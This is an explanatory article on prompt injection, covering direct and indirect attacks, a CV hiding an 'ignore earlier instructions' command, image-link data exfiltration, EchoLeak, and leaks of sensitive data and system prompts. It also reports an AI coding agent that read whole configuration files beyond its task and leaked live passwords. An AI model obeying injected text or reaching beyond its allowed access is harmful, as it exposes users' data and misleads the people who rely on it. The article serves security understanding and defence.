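# Prompt injection and its harms: exposed private information, biased judgements and incorrect outputs

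## What prompt injection is and which harms are attributed to it

Prompt injection is text that changes the behaviour of a generative AI system in ways the application's developer did not intend. These systems run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Many people use the term for tricks that get a chatbot to write something its maker has forbidden, but security bodies use it more broadly. They attribute exposed private data, false or slanted answers, and unauthorised actions to prompt injection, and these often harm people who have typed nothing unusual.

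### How instructions and data come to share one context

An LLM application rarely sends the model only the user's question. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. The developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types, tells the model to be helpful and concise. The user asks for a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020, and then for its operating cash flow. Before the model answers, the application searches a store of documents and retrieves the company's results announcement for that quarter. It joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the announcement into one input, called the context, and the model bases its answer on all of it.

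Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The user sees only the questions and answers, while the system prompt and retrieved documents make up a hidden context. An agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a web browser or an email account. Each tool's result goes into the context before the model picks the next step. A stranger may have written some of the retrieved documents or the text in the tool results.

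Developers use role tags to mark where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's output begins and ends, and they train current models to give some roles more authority than others. But the model receives the tags and the text between them as a single stream of tokens (the fragments it reads and predicts). No separate mechanism stops it from treating a sentence in a tool's output as a command, so the protection depends on training, which can fail.

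Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the boundary inside the models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell which role tag surrounded a passage. Every training passage appeared under every tag, so the probes could learn only what the tags themselves changed. The researchers then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights. With the correct tags, the probes assigned the model's private reasoning to the "reasoning" role with 85% probability. Without any tags, the figure was 83%. When the researchers tagged the entire conversation as user input, it was 85% again and the probability of "user" was 2%, so how the text sounded had outweighed its tag. This was one transcript, but they found the same pattern in other models. They also measured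 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes registered the least confusion and 70% where they registered the most.

Not every injection works. In another test by Ye and colleagues, an agent summarised a web page containing a hidden, fake user command to upload a file of secrets. Most of the models complied in 0–2% of runs, but gpt-oss-20b complied in 26%. A more elaborate attack raised the rate to between 56% and 70% for every model. They attribute the gap to memorisation, arguing that training has taught the models to refuse familiar attacks but not to track where a text came from. If they are right, a good score on a published set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

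### A worked case: the CV with hidden text

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a compact example of how the mixing does damage. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025, describes a system that helps recruiters sift applications. (He is the centre's technical director for platforms research; the NCSC belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ and withholds most staff surnames.)

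The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and the application adds each candidate's CV to the context. One candidate has included an instruction, invisible to human readers, to ignore earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives this instruction along with the rest of the CV. If the model follows it, the recruiter receives an approval that looks like an honest assessment.

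The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system and only sent in a document, as every applicant does. The result was a wrong judgement, which harms the employer and whichever applicant would otherwise have had the interview. No data leaked, and the model wrote nothing its restrictions forbid.

The CV trick shows how prompt injection can work, but it is not evidence of how often the trick is used. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* describes it as possible "at least in theory", and mentions it alongside attacks that had already exposed the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and stolen secrets through GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot.

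### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The CV is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone places the text in material the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a document, without needing access to the system. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the text. A jailbreak is an attack that makes a model produce content its restrictions forbid. "Direct" and "indirect" describe how the text arrives, while "jailbreak" describes what the attacker wants, so an injection of either kind may or may not also be a jailbreak. A customer who talks a shop's support chatbot into printing its system prompt has carried out a direct injection but not a jailbreak. Someone who plants a jailbreak in a web page for another person's chatbot to read has carried out both an indirect injection and a jailbreak.

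People disagree about whether jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes forbidden content out of a model, is a form of prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, classifies it as one. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", disagrees and has complained that people use the term when they mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). In his definitions, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. Under these definitions, a user who prompts a model directly, without such an application, is not performing prompt injection.

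NIST's scheme falls somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues call any attack by the system's main user a "direct prompting attack", and reserve "direct prompt injection" for cases where that user's instructions follow higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt. They define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack on output restrictions, but also list jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection.

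Who is harmed depends largely on the route of the attack. The user is the attacker in a direct attack, but in an indirect one the attacker is a third party and, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the victim is often the user. An account of prompt injection that covers only jailbreaks therefore leaves out these victims.

Prompt injection can also occur without an attacker. OWASP gives the example of a company that puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction uses an LLM to polish a CV for the job and triggers the detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's August 2026 edition still covers input from both legitimate and malicious users, and uses the developer's intention as the standard.

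### From a mistranslation to indirect injection

The first widely discussed examples of prompt injection involved incorrect outputs. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted prompts that asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and return a taunt, and GPT-3 returned the taunt. When Goodside added a warning to the original request that the passage might contain tricks, GPT-3 still returned the taunt.

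A day later, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He argued that it was a security flaw because companies were already building products by joining a user's text to a prompt they had written in advance. He also got GPT-3 to reproduce one of these prompts in full. On 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. Within a week of Goodside's post, people had used the technique to produce a false translation, a leaked prompt and a threat.

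All these attackers addressed the model themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, asked what happens when somebody else's text does the prompting, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Their point was that once an application retrieves outside material, processing that material resembles running code from a stranger. They drew up a list of threats from older classifications of cyberattacks:

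- information gathering, such as taking a user's credentials or chat history;
- fraud, including links to phishing sites;
- intrusion into connected systems, with the option of persisting across sessions;
- malware, including injections that spread from one mailbox to the next;
- manipulated content, meaning wrong summaries, slanted answers and suppressed sources;
- loss of availability, when the system slows down or stops being useful.

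They tested many of these on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser, and on mock applications with search, email, an address book and a memory. In one session, a researcher played a journalist asking about the weather. Bing Chat turned the conversation to the journalist's work and asked whether he wrote under his real name. Once it had a name, it pressed him to follow a link containing a code based on that name. The planted prompt set only the goal of persuading the user without arousing suspicion, and suggested no topic or technique. The team also found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but acted on one that came from a page.

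Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks but did not report success rates. Their mock applications served prepared content, and their Bing Chat tests used pages on the researchers' own machines. Their injection against GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger projects. The paper showed that the harms were possible on products then in public use, but its results can't be used to estimate how likely those harms were, let alone how likely they are with current models.

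### The "inherently confusable deputy"

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into such a command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it, which may expose or destroy records. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database cannot interpret the text as a command.

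Willison hoped that LLMs would gain something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had both slots and was still vulnerable to injections in the data slot. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no idea how to prevent prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that the two-slot solution looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

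People still compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and call this "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. He argues that a parameterised query works because carrying out instructions and storing or using data are different operations in a database, so a fix can keep them separate. An LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, which leaves a fix with no such operations to separate. Training a model to prefer instructions, marking the data, and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

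David C also compares an LLM to what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who has none. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", and its owner can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

The two positions are closer than the title of his post suggests. NIST's remark concerns the cause of the weakness, and David C grants that prompt injection looks at first like one more case of data treated as instructions. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, also warn that current mitigations do not give full protection, and suggest that designers assume injections will happen. The difference between the positions affects what a security team does next. A team that has SQL injection in mind will look for the proper fix, apply it and consider the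 problem solved, while a team that treats the model as a confusable deputy will ask what the model can access. For a system with tools, David C puts the possible impact at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, so the size of the harm depends on the permissions the developer chose.

He hedges his claim that the problem is permanent, writing that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection, and he bases this on how LLMs work now. The deputy comparison fits stolen data and unauthorised actions, where the attacker borrows the system's access, better than it fits his own CV example. The model in that example may have no tools at all, and it can do harm only because a recruiter relies on its verdict. Taking away its access to other systems would not help that recruiter.

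### Weakness, attack, effect and harm

Writers use "prompt injection" to mean a weakness, an attack, its immediate effect or the resulting harm, which don't always occur together. The weakness is that the system holds instructions and data in the same context, with nothing to enforce a boundary between them. An attack is an attempt to exploit this weakness. The immediate effect is whatever the system then does differently, and the harm is the loss to a person or an organisation. The cases below all involve the same weakness.

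| Case | Attack | Immediate effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening (David C) | A candidate hides an instruction in a CV | The model returns an approval | The employer interviews the wrong person and another applicant loses a chance |
| Web page summary (OWASP) | Someone hides instructions in a page | The model inserts an image that links to an outside address | The user's private conversation leaves the system |
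| Document search (OWASP) | Someone alters a document that a RAG application retrieves | The model gives a misleading answer | Depends on whether anyone acts on the answer |
| Translation test (Willison) | Goodside adds a counter-instruction to the passage | GPT-3 returns a taunt | None |

An attack can fail, as plain injections did against most of the models Ye and colleagues tested. A successful attack can also be harmless. For example, one of Greshake and colleagues' mock applications followed instructions from a simulated attacker's server and began talking like a pirate. A recruiter who reads the CV herself may also catch the false approval before it does any harm.

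These harms can also occur without an attack. Users put personal data into models that later expose it to others, and models make up facts without being manipulated, so a leaked record or a false answer does not prove that an injection took place. A low count of incidents does not prove that the weakness is small, either. According to Infosecurity Magazine, recorded incidents alone would not have put prompt injection in OWASP's 2026 top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop such attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach the public databases. This explanation is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it.

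### The harms on OWASP's list

OWASP's 2025 entry names six outcomes of prompt injection and adds that there may be others:

- disclosure of sensitive information;
- exposure of details about the AI system, including its system prompt;
- manipulated content, which leads to incorrect or biased outputs;
- unauthorised access to functions that the model can use;
- arbitrary commands run in connected systems;
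- manipulation of critical decisions.

According to OWASP, how severe any of these becomes depends on the business setting and on how much freedom to act the developer has given the model. The list mixes effects with harms. Unauthorised access to a function, for example, is an effect, and the harm it causes depends on whether the function looks up a train time or sends a payment. The entries also overlap, since the doctored CV yields both a manipulated output and a manipulated decision. "Incorrect or biased" combines two failures, which need different evidence. A reader can check a wrong summary against its source, but a biased ranking of candidates may contain no false statement, so detecting it requires knowing how the model would have ranked them without the injected text.

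OWASP's list of six also omits loss of availability, which both NIST and Greshake and colleagues count as a result of injection. It omits forbidden content too, which is the result people have in mind when they equate prompt injection with jailbreaking. OWASP mentions harmful content only in its general definition.

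## Sensitive-information disclosure, with and without an attacker

Disclosure of sensitive information, the first harm on OWASP's 2025 list, can happen without prompt injection. A search may return a file the user has no right to see, or a company that handles the prompt may keep a copy and leak it.

### What counts as sensitive, and what counts as disclosure

OWASP's 2025 entry on sensitive information covers personal details, financial and health records, confidential business data, security credentials and legal documents. Some of these are privileged records, such as medical notes or a lawyer's letters, which only a few people may see under law or professional duty. Most of this information is harmful to disclose because of what it reveals, but credentials (passwords, access keys and the tokens that programs use to identify themselves) are harmful to disclose because they give whoever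 obtains them access to another system. The damage then depends on what that system contains.

An AI system can hold such data without disclosing it, and whether an answer counts as a disclosure depends on who receives it. A payroll assistant, for example, needs salaries in its context to do its job. It works properly when it gives the payroll manager an engineer's salary, but it discloses personal data if it gives the same figure to the engineer's colleague.

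Guidelines from October 2023 similarly bar staff at the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Staff may still use closed models on the government's own premises if the material's classification allows it and someone has confirmed that the environment is secure.

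Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach can happen without an attacker. Article 4 defines it as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The term differs from disclosure as security people use the word. It includes loss of data, so a company that accidentally wipes its only customer database has suffered a personal data breach even if no outsider saw a record. It also covers only personal data, so a chatbot that prints a firm's unreleased source code has disclosed a business secret without necessarily causing a personal data breach.

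Sensitive data can also leak through channels other than the model's answer. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, lists several that OWASP's current entry covers, including the arguments a model passes to its tools, its reasoning traces, logs, and patterns in timing or length. Whisper Leak, an attack Microsoft disclosed in November 2025, lets someone who can watch encrypted traffic, for example from the same Wi-Fi network, infer whether a prompt is about a chosen topic without recovering the text. The topic alone may be sensitive if the user is asking about an illness or a banned political party. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports a success rate above 98% in a proof-of-concept test on models from several companies, including OpenAI and Mistral.

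### Memorised training data

A model trained to predict text ends up able to reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. If one of those passages contains a phone number, anyone who can prompt the model to reproduce that passage learns the number, even if the person it belongs to has never used the model.

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of a model disclosing its training data in November 2023, using gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT. They prompted it with repeated tokens until it stopped behaving like a chatbot and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. HackerDNA reports that they extracted more than 10,000 unique memorised examples for roughly $200 in usage fees. They needed no planted document and only the access any paying customer had.

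That figure counts memorised passages of every kind, not just private records, and it comes from a model several generations old. OWASP still cites the attack in its August 2026 edition, but that does not show that it works on current models.

A 2025 investigation found passwords and keys in data used to train AI models. Truffle Security, a company that searches for exposed credentials, scanned the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages on which many AI developers train their models. *В наборе данных для обучения ИИ нашли 12 000 ключей API* (2025), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, reports that the scan covered about 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. Truffle found 11,908 passwords, keys and similar secrets that web developers had left in the code of public pages. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029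 times across 1,871 subdomains. This repetition matters because models more readily memorise text that occurs more often in training.

The scan does not show that any model would reproduce these keys. AI developers filter their training data, although they struggle to remove everything confidential. The web developers had also already disclosed the keys by publishing them on the open web. Truffle helped the owners revoke several thousand keys, which would not be possible with a leaked home address.

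The stakes are higher when the training data was private. A company can fine-tune a model, or train it further, on its own material. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left in public code. The key gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models, some of which appeared to have been fine-tuned on data from SpaceX or Tesla. GitGuardian, another company that looks for exposed credentials, warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. There is no report of anyone using it to extract company data, although anyone who found it during those two months could have tried.

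### Data that users hand over

Users type or paste in much of the sensitive material in AI systems. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract has given the contract to whoever runs the chatbot. This may already be a disclosure, depending on what the employer and the other party to the contract allow, which the employee may not know.

Government data can be exposed in the same way. In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that officials of Musk's Department of Government Efficiency were feeding data from across the US Education Department into AI tools. The Post's reporters, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, warned that this puts the data in the possession of the system's operator and makes a leak or theft more likely, though they had not found a leak.

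Some rules on disclosure apply to the people who enter information into AI systems, and others apply to the providers that receive it. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office told government staff in July 2026 not to enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms. In mainland China, as anoni.net explains, measures in force since August 2023 bar providers of public AI services from unlawfully keeping input records that can identify a user, or unlawfully passing users' input to others. The first kind of rule fails when one hurried employee ignores it, and customers usually can't observe whether providers follow the second.

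### Retrieved records and shared memory

Retrieval-augmented generation can also leak private information when the model works as intended. Suppose a company connects its assistant to a shared drive where someone once saved a spreadsheet of redundancy plans that all staff can open. Nobody noticed because they didn't know where to look. When an employee asks the assistant about plans for next year, the search finds the spreadsheet and the model summarises it accurately. HackerDNA claims that most real leaks happen this way, with the system returning "exactly what it was built to return". It gives no figures to support "most", but the mechanism is plausible because the access rights were already wrong before the company added the assistant.

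A subtler leak can occur when several client companies, or tenants, share one system. The application converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and answers a query by finding the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Many applications search all tenants' documents and then remove those the user isn't allowed to see. The user receives only permitted documents, but the number of results, their similarity scores and the response time may still depend on the removed ones. Someone at one company who searches for a planned merger might learn that another company's files contain something very similar.

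Conventional bugs make this worse. According to HackerDNA, OWASP cites login and authorisation flaws in Milvus, a database for embeddings, and RAGFlow, a retrieval system, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The same problem affects memory. Many assistants save notes from one session for later ones, and often fetch them with the same kind of similarity search. If the store doesn't separate users properly, one person's notes can enter another person's context. Similarly, a semantic cache, which saves answers and reuses them for similar questions, could give an ordinary employee an answer that the system wrote for a manager. Even a single user's store can cause a disclosure, for example when the assistant drafts an email to a colleague and includes a detail from a private conversation about an illness.

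To prevent these leaks, the application has to check who is asking before it puts a record into the context, because the model can't repeat a record it never received. Training the model to resist injections would not prevent any of these leaks.

### The coding agent that read whole configuration files

An agent can fetch sensitive data that nobody gave it. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, which holds a program's settings, during a routine code review. The assistant then read all the variables on the computer, where developers often keep credentials, and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed passwords for systems in active use, as well as tokens for human-resources software.

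The leak began with a missing file, and no injected instruction was involved. The agent was trying to finish a legitimate task and read far more than the task needed. Udinmwen also blames a lack of institutional memory, with agents ignoring past warnings. A person who caused such a leak would probably remember it the next day, but an agent that starts each session afresh has to be given the warning again. Running the agent under an account that can't open the file is a better solution.

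The confession in the headline is weak evidence on its own, because a model generates an account of its actions in the same way as any other text and can get it wrong. A log of the files the agent opened and the data it sent would be stronger evidence. The case is also a single incident, with no indication of how many code reviews pass without one.

Whatever an agent reads goes into its context, and the context goes to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs on the user's own machines. So a password that had never left a developer's laptop can reach an outside company's servers without anyone deciding to share it.

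### The Dragos study of prompts in transit

A prompt often passes through several companies. A developer may send it to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers many models through a single interface. The aggregator forwards each request to an inference provider, which runs the models on its own hardware. The provider may pass the request on to another company. Every company along the way can see the full prompt and the response. Microsoft (2026) observes that the gateways businesses place between users and models also concentrate credentials and access to data.

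*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of what happens to prompts along these routes. HD Moore created the hacking toolkit Metasploit and is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. No legitimate system had any reason to use these tokens, which included unique web addresses and working keys for empty accounts at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.

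UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the team put each secret into only one request to one provider, so they could trace a used key to the prompt it came from. To test resellers, the team sent identical requests for the same model through different sellers and checked which ones triggered an alarm. They also used error messages and image requests to map about 2,000 routes, and Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that hundreds of these passed through a system the team could not identify.

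The most serious finding was that attackers had broken into three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add their own users to the accounts. Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data at the entrance to the provider's systems, because the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them. Prompt injection therefore can't explain the theft of those requests.

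Other leaks involved no break-in. In one marketplace, which Dragos does not name, each request goes to the cheapest reseller, who can read and keep the prompts by turning on ordinary request logging. The sellers that Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried the fake logins one at a time.

Privacy settings also gave less protection than customers might expect. Many providers offer Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which they do not routinely store a prompt after processing it. Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory visited the planted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those that Dragos had marked ZDR or "no data collection". Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes another case, in which someone in China opened a planted link 24 days after Dragos had sent it.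 Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning that the company that receives the request may honour the setting while the next company in the chain does not.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some of them only as a precaution. It added that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Several providers then published explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises:

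- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for a code repository, which allowed a third party to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that handled requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- Novita said that a routing error had sent some requests for models made by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

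ENTER.CO also names these as the three providers that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter's notice links to their statements but doesn't identify the removed companies, so ENTER.CO may be guessing.

These admissions lend some support to the study, whose authors work for a company that sells security products, but the study is not a survey of the industry. Dragos has not named the breached hosts, and Techno-Science points out that the results do not show that every AI provider discloses its customers' conversations. Nobody can estimate an ordinary user's risk from the two million prompts and few hundred stolen keys, because ordinary users' prompts take other routes. The method can also miss leaks, since it detects a thief who copies a prompt only if the thief uses the bait. Attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts along with the bait, as Dragos says, but that remains an inference.

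The alarms also differ in how strongly they suggest misuse. A login with a stolen key shows that someone tried to exploit what they had read, but software may visit a web address automatically. MiniMax gave this explanation on 24 November, saying that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and visited some of them. The company said it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties, and anoni.net reports that MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed. Even if this account is right, the monitoring kept addresses from requests whose senders had asked for nothing to be kept. A web address can itself be a secret, for instance when it opens a private document for anyone who has the link.

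### System prompts and other hidden context

A leaked system prompt is less clearly harmful. A model can repeat or paraphrase its system prompt, as GPT-3 did for Willison in 2022. Developers can tell the model to refuse, but it may disclose the prompt anyway. Even if it never prints the text, users can infer parts of it from what the model will and won't do. Extracted text also needs checking, because the model may make up some of the instructions. Text is more likely to be genuine if the same wording comes back in separate conversations.

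A leaked system prompt is arguably harmless if it holds no secrets. For example, a shop's chatbot might have a system prompt telling it to be polite, to answer in the customer's language and not to discuss competitors. Anyone who reads this learns little that they could not have learned by chatting with the bot. If the prompt contains no passwords, and ordinary software outside the model decides who may see an order or receive a refund, reading the prompt doesn't let anyone do anything they couldn't do before. OWASP's 2025 entry on System Prompt Leakage took much the same view. It said that the real risk came from what the prompt contained and from the protections that developers had wrongly entrusted to it, and that nobody should treat a system prompt as a secret or as a security control.

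An attacker can use information that isn't secret in the usual sense. Akamai's security testers found that assistants often withheld sensitive information when asked for it directly, but disclosed their tools, access and limits much more readily. Akamai calls gathering these details "AI reconnaissance", because an attacker can use them to write a request that looks legitimate. Similarly, according to a talk abstract published by the training organisation SANS, leaked system prompts often reveal business logic, escalation paths and the steps a company uses to authenticate people. A fraudster could use such a prompt to learn which phrase moves a call to a supervisor, even if the prompt contains no passwords.

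Some system prompts contain credentials. HackerDNA calls extracting a system prompt "a fun demo" and says the important finding is what the prompt reveals, whether a password, a filter's logic, or the names of tools and the input format they expect.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the first describes a leak from a well-built system and the second describes what attackers get from the systems companies actually build. For example, the leaked prompt might show that the shop's chatbot can call a refund function and should approve refunds only below £50. If the payment software enforces the limit, the leak only saves an attacker some guesswork. If the limit is only in the prompt, the attacker now knows which instruction to get the model to ignore. The flaw existed before the leak, but the leak made it easier to find. So the harmlessness argument holds only under conditions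 that an outsider can't check and that the developer may have got wrong. Akamai and SANS, on the other side, don't measure how often a leaked prompt leads to a successful attack, and Akamai sells protection against such attacks.

In August 2026 OWASP replaced System Prompt Leakage with a broader entry called Hidden Context Exposure. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, explains that the old name suggested a narrow problem, in which an attacker extracts one text and learns its instructions. The new entry also covers the rest of the hidden context, including tool and function descriptions, retrieved policy text, and any other material the application assembles for the model. In an agent, a tool description may be more useful to an attacker than the system prompt because it shows what the agent can do and what input each action requires.

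The new entry treats exposure mainly as something that makes other risks worse. An attacker can use leaked rules about the model's behaviour to aim an injection, and leaked tool descriptions to see which of the agent's powers are worth abusing. Exposing a password in the context, however, counts as sensitive-information disclosure in its own right. OWASP therefore rates leaks of hidden context from informational to critical, reserving critical for those that can lead to remote code execution or large-scale data theft. This largely settles the dispute over system prompts, because leaks no longer all carry the same weight.

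OWASP advises developers to assume that hidden context is discoverable and to treat nothing in it as a secret. Rich Harang of Nvidia put it more bluntly at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, saying that "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it" (quoted in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, 2025). Developers can easily follow this advice for passwords by keeping them in the software that calls the tool and out of the model's context. But an assistant that summarises a patient's notes for a doctor must have those notes in its context, even though they are secret from nearly everyone else. The most a developer can do is limit the context to records the current user is allowed to see, which protects the patient only while nobody but the doctor is directing the model.

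## How injected instructions steal private data

An indirect prompt injection lets a stranger, as well as the user, direct the model. Checking the doctor's access rights does not prevent theft, because she is allowed to see the notes and the assistant reads them on her behalf. The stranger only has to get the assistant to send them out. Security engineers call this data exfiltration, the transfer of data out of a system to an attacker.

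Most of the evidence about such thefts comes from researchers who attacked their own accounts or a simulated system. Their work demonstrates a vulnerability, which is weaker evidence of harm than an attempted attack on a real target. A confirmed loss is stronger evidence than either.

### From hostile text to stolen data

A theft of this kind takes four steps:

1. The attacker's text enters the context, perhaps because the user asks for a summary of a web page or because a search retrieves an email the attacker sent.
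2. The model follows the text as if it were an instruction from the user or the developer.
3. The system reads data that the victim may see. Some of it may already be in the context, such as the conversation so far, and a tool may fetch the rest.
4. The data leaves through a channel that the attacker can observe.

Even a chatbot that only writes answers can leak private data, because a web address can carry it. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full address to the server that holds it, and almost any text can go at the end of that address. If an injection gets a model to write the address of an image on the attacker's server, with the user's phone number at the end, the user's browser sends the number to the attacker when it tries to display the image. A link works the same way, but only if the user clicks it. An agent can leak data without the user's browser if it can open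 the address itself, send a message or edit a file that the attacker can read.

*Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a December 2024 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated data theft through images. xAI's chatbot, Grok, displayed images from outside servers in the iOS app of the social network X. An injected instruction made it send the earlier part of a chat to the researcher's server.

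*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) describes an attack that used ChatGPT's ability to open web addresses, which Claude, Bing and Gemini did not offer at the time. ChatGPT's new memory feature made the attack worse because an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to watch for particular personal details, which the victim might type long after reading the page that contained the injection.

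### Willison's "lethal trifecta"

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, turned cases like these into a rule that people can apply without studying any particular attack. He warns that an attacker can steal data from a system that combines three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
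- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

An attacker can place instructions in untrusted content that the model reads, and use the model's ability to communicate externally to receive the private data it can access. Willison assumes that the model will follow the injected instructions, and these three conditions do not explain why it does.

A single tool can supply all three capabilities. In May 2025, researchers attacked GitHub's official connector for AI assistants. It could read the user's private code as well as public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), where an attacker could read the private material. An email tool can also supply all three. Anyone can write to the inbox, which holds private messages such as password resets, and the assistant may be able to forward them.

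Willison lists 17 such attacks from April 2023 to June 2025 on products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. He presents them as researchers' reports, so they count as demonstrated vulnerabilities. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that leaked the data. This kind of fix leaves the model as easy to trick as before, and a later feature that loads outside addresses could let data out again.

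He worries more about people who combine tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to other applications, makes it easy to add a mail tool from one maker and a web tool from another. Each tool may be safe alone, but neither maker can see that the user has completed the trifecta.

### EchoLeak: one email to a Copilot user

EchoLeak is the best-documented case of the whole chain working against a major commercial product. The vulnerability, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office applications. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, discovered it. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

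Copilot is a RAG system that searches an employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee, and that email becomes part of the material Copilot searches.

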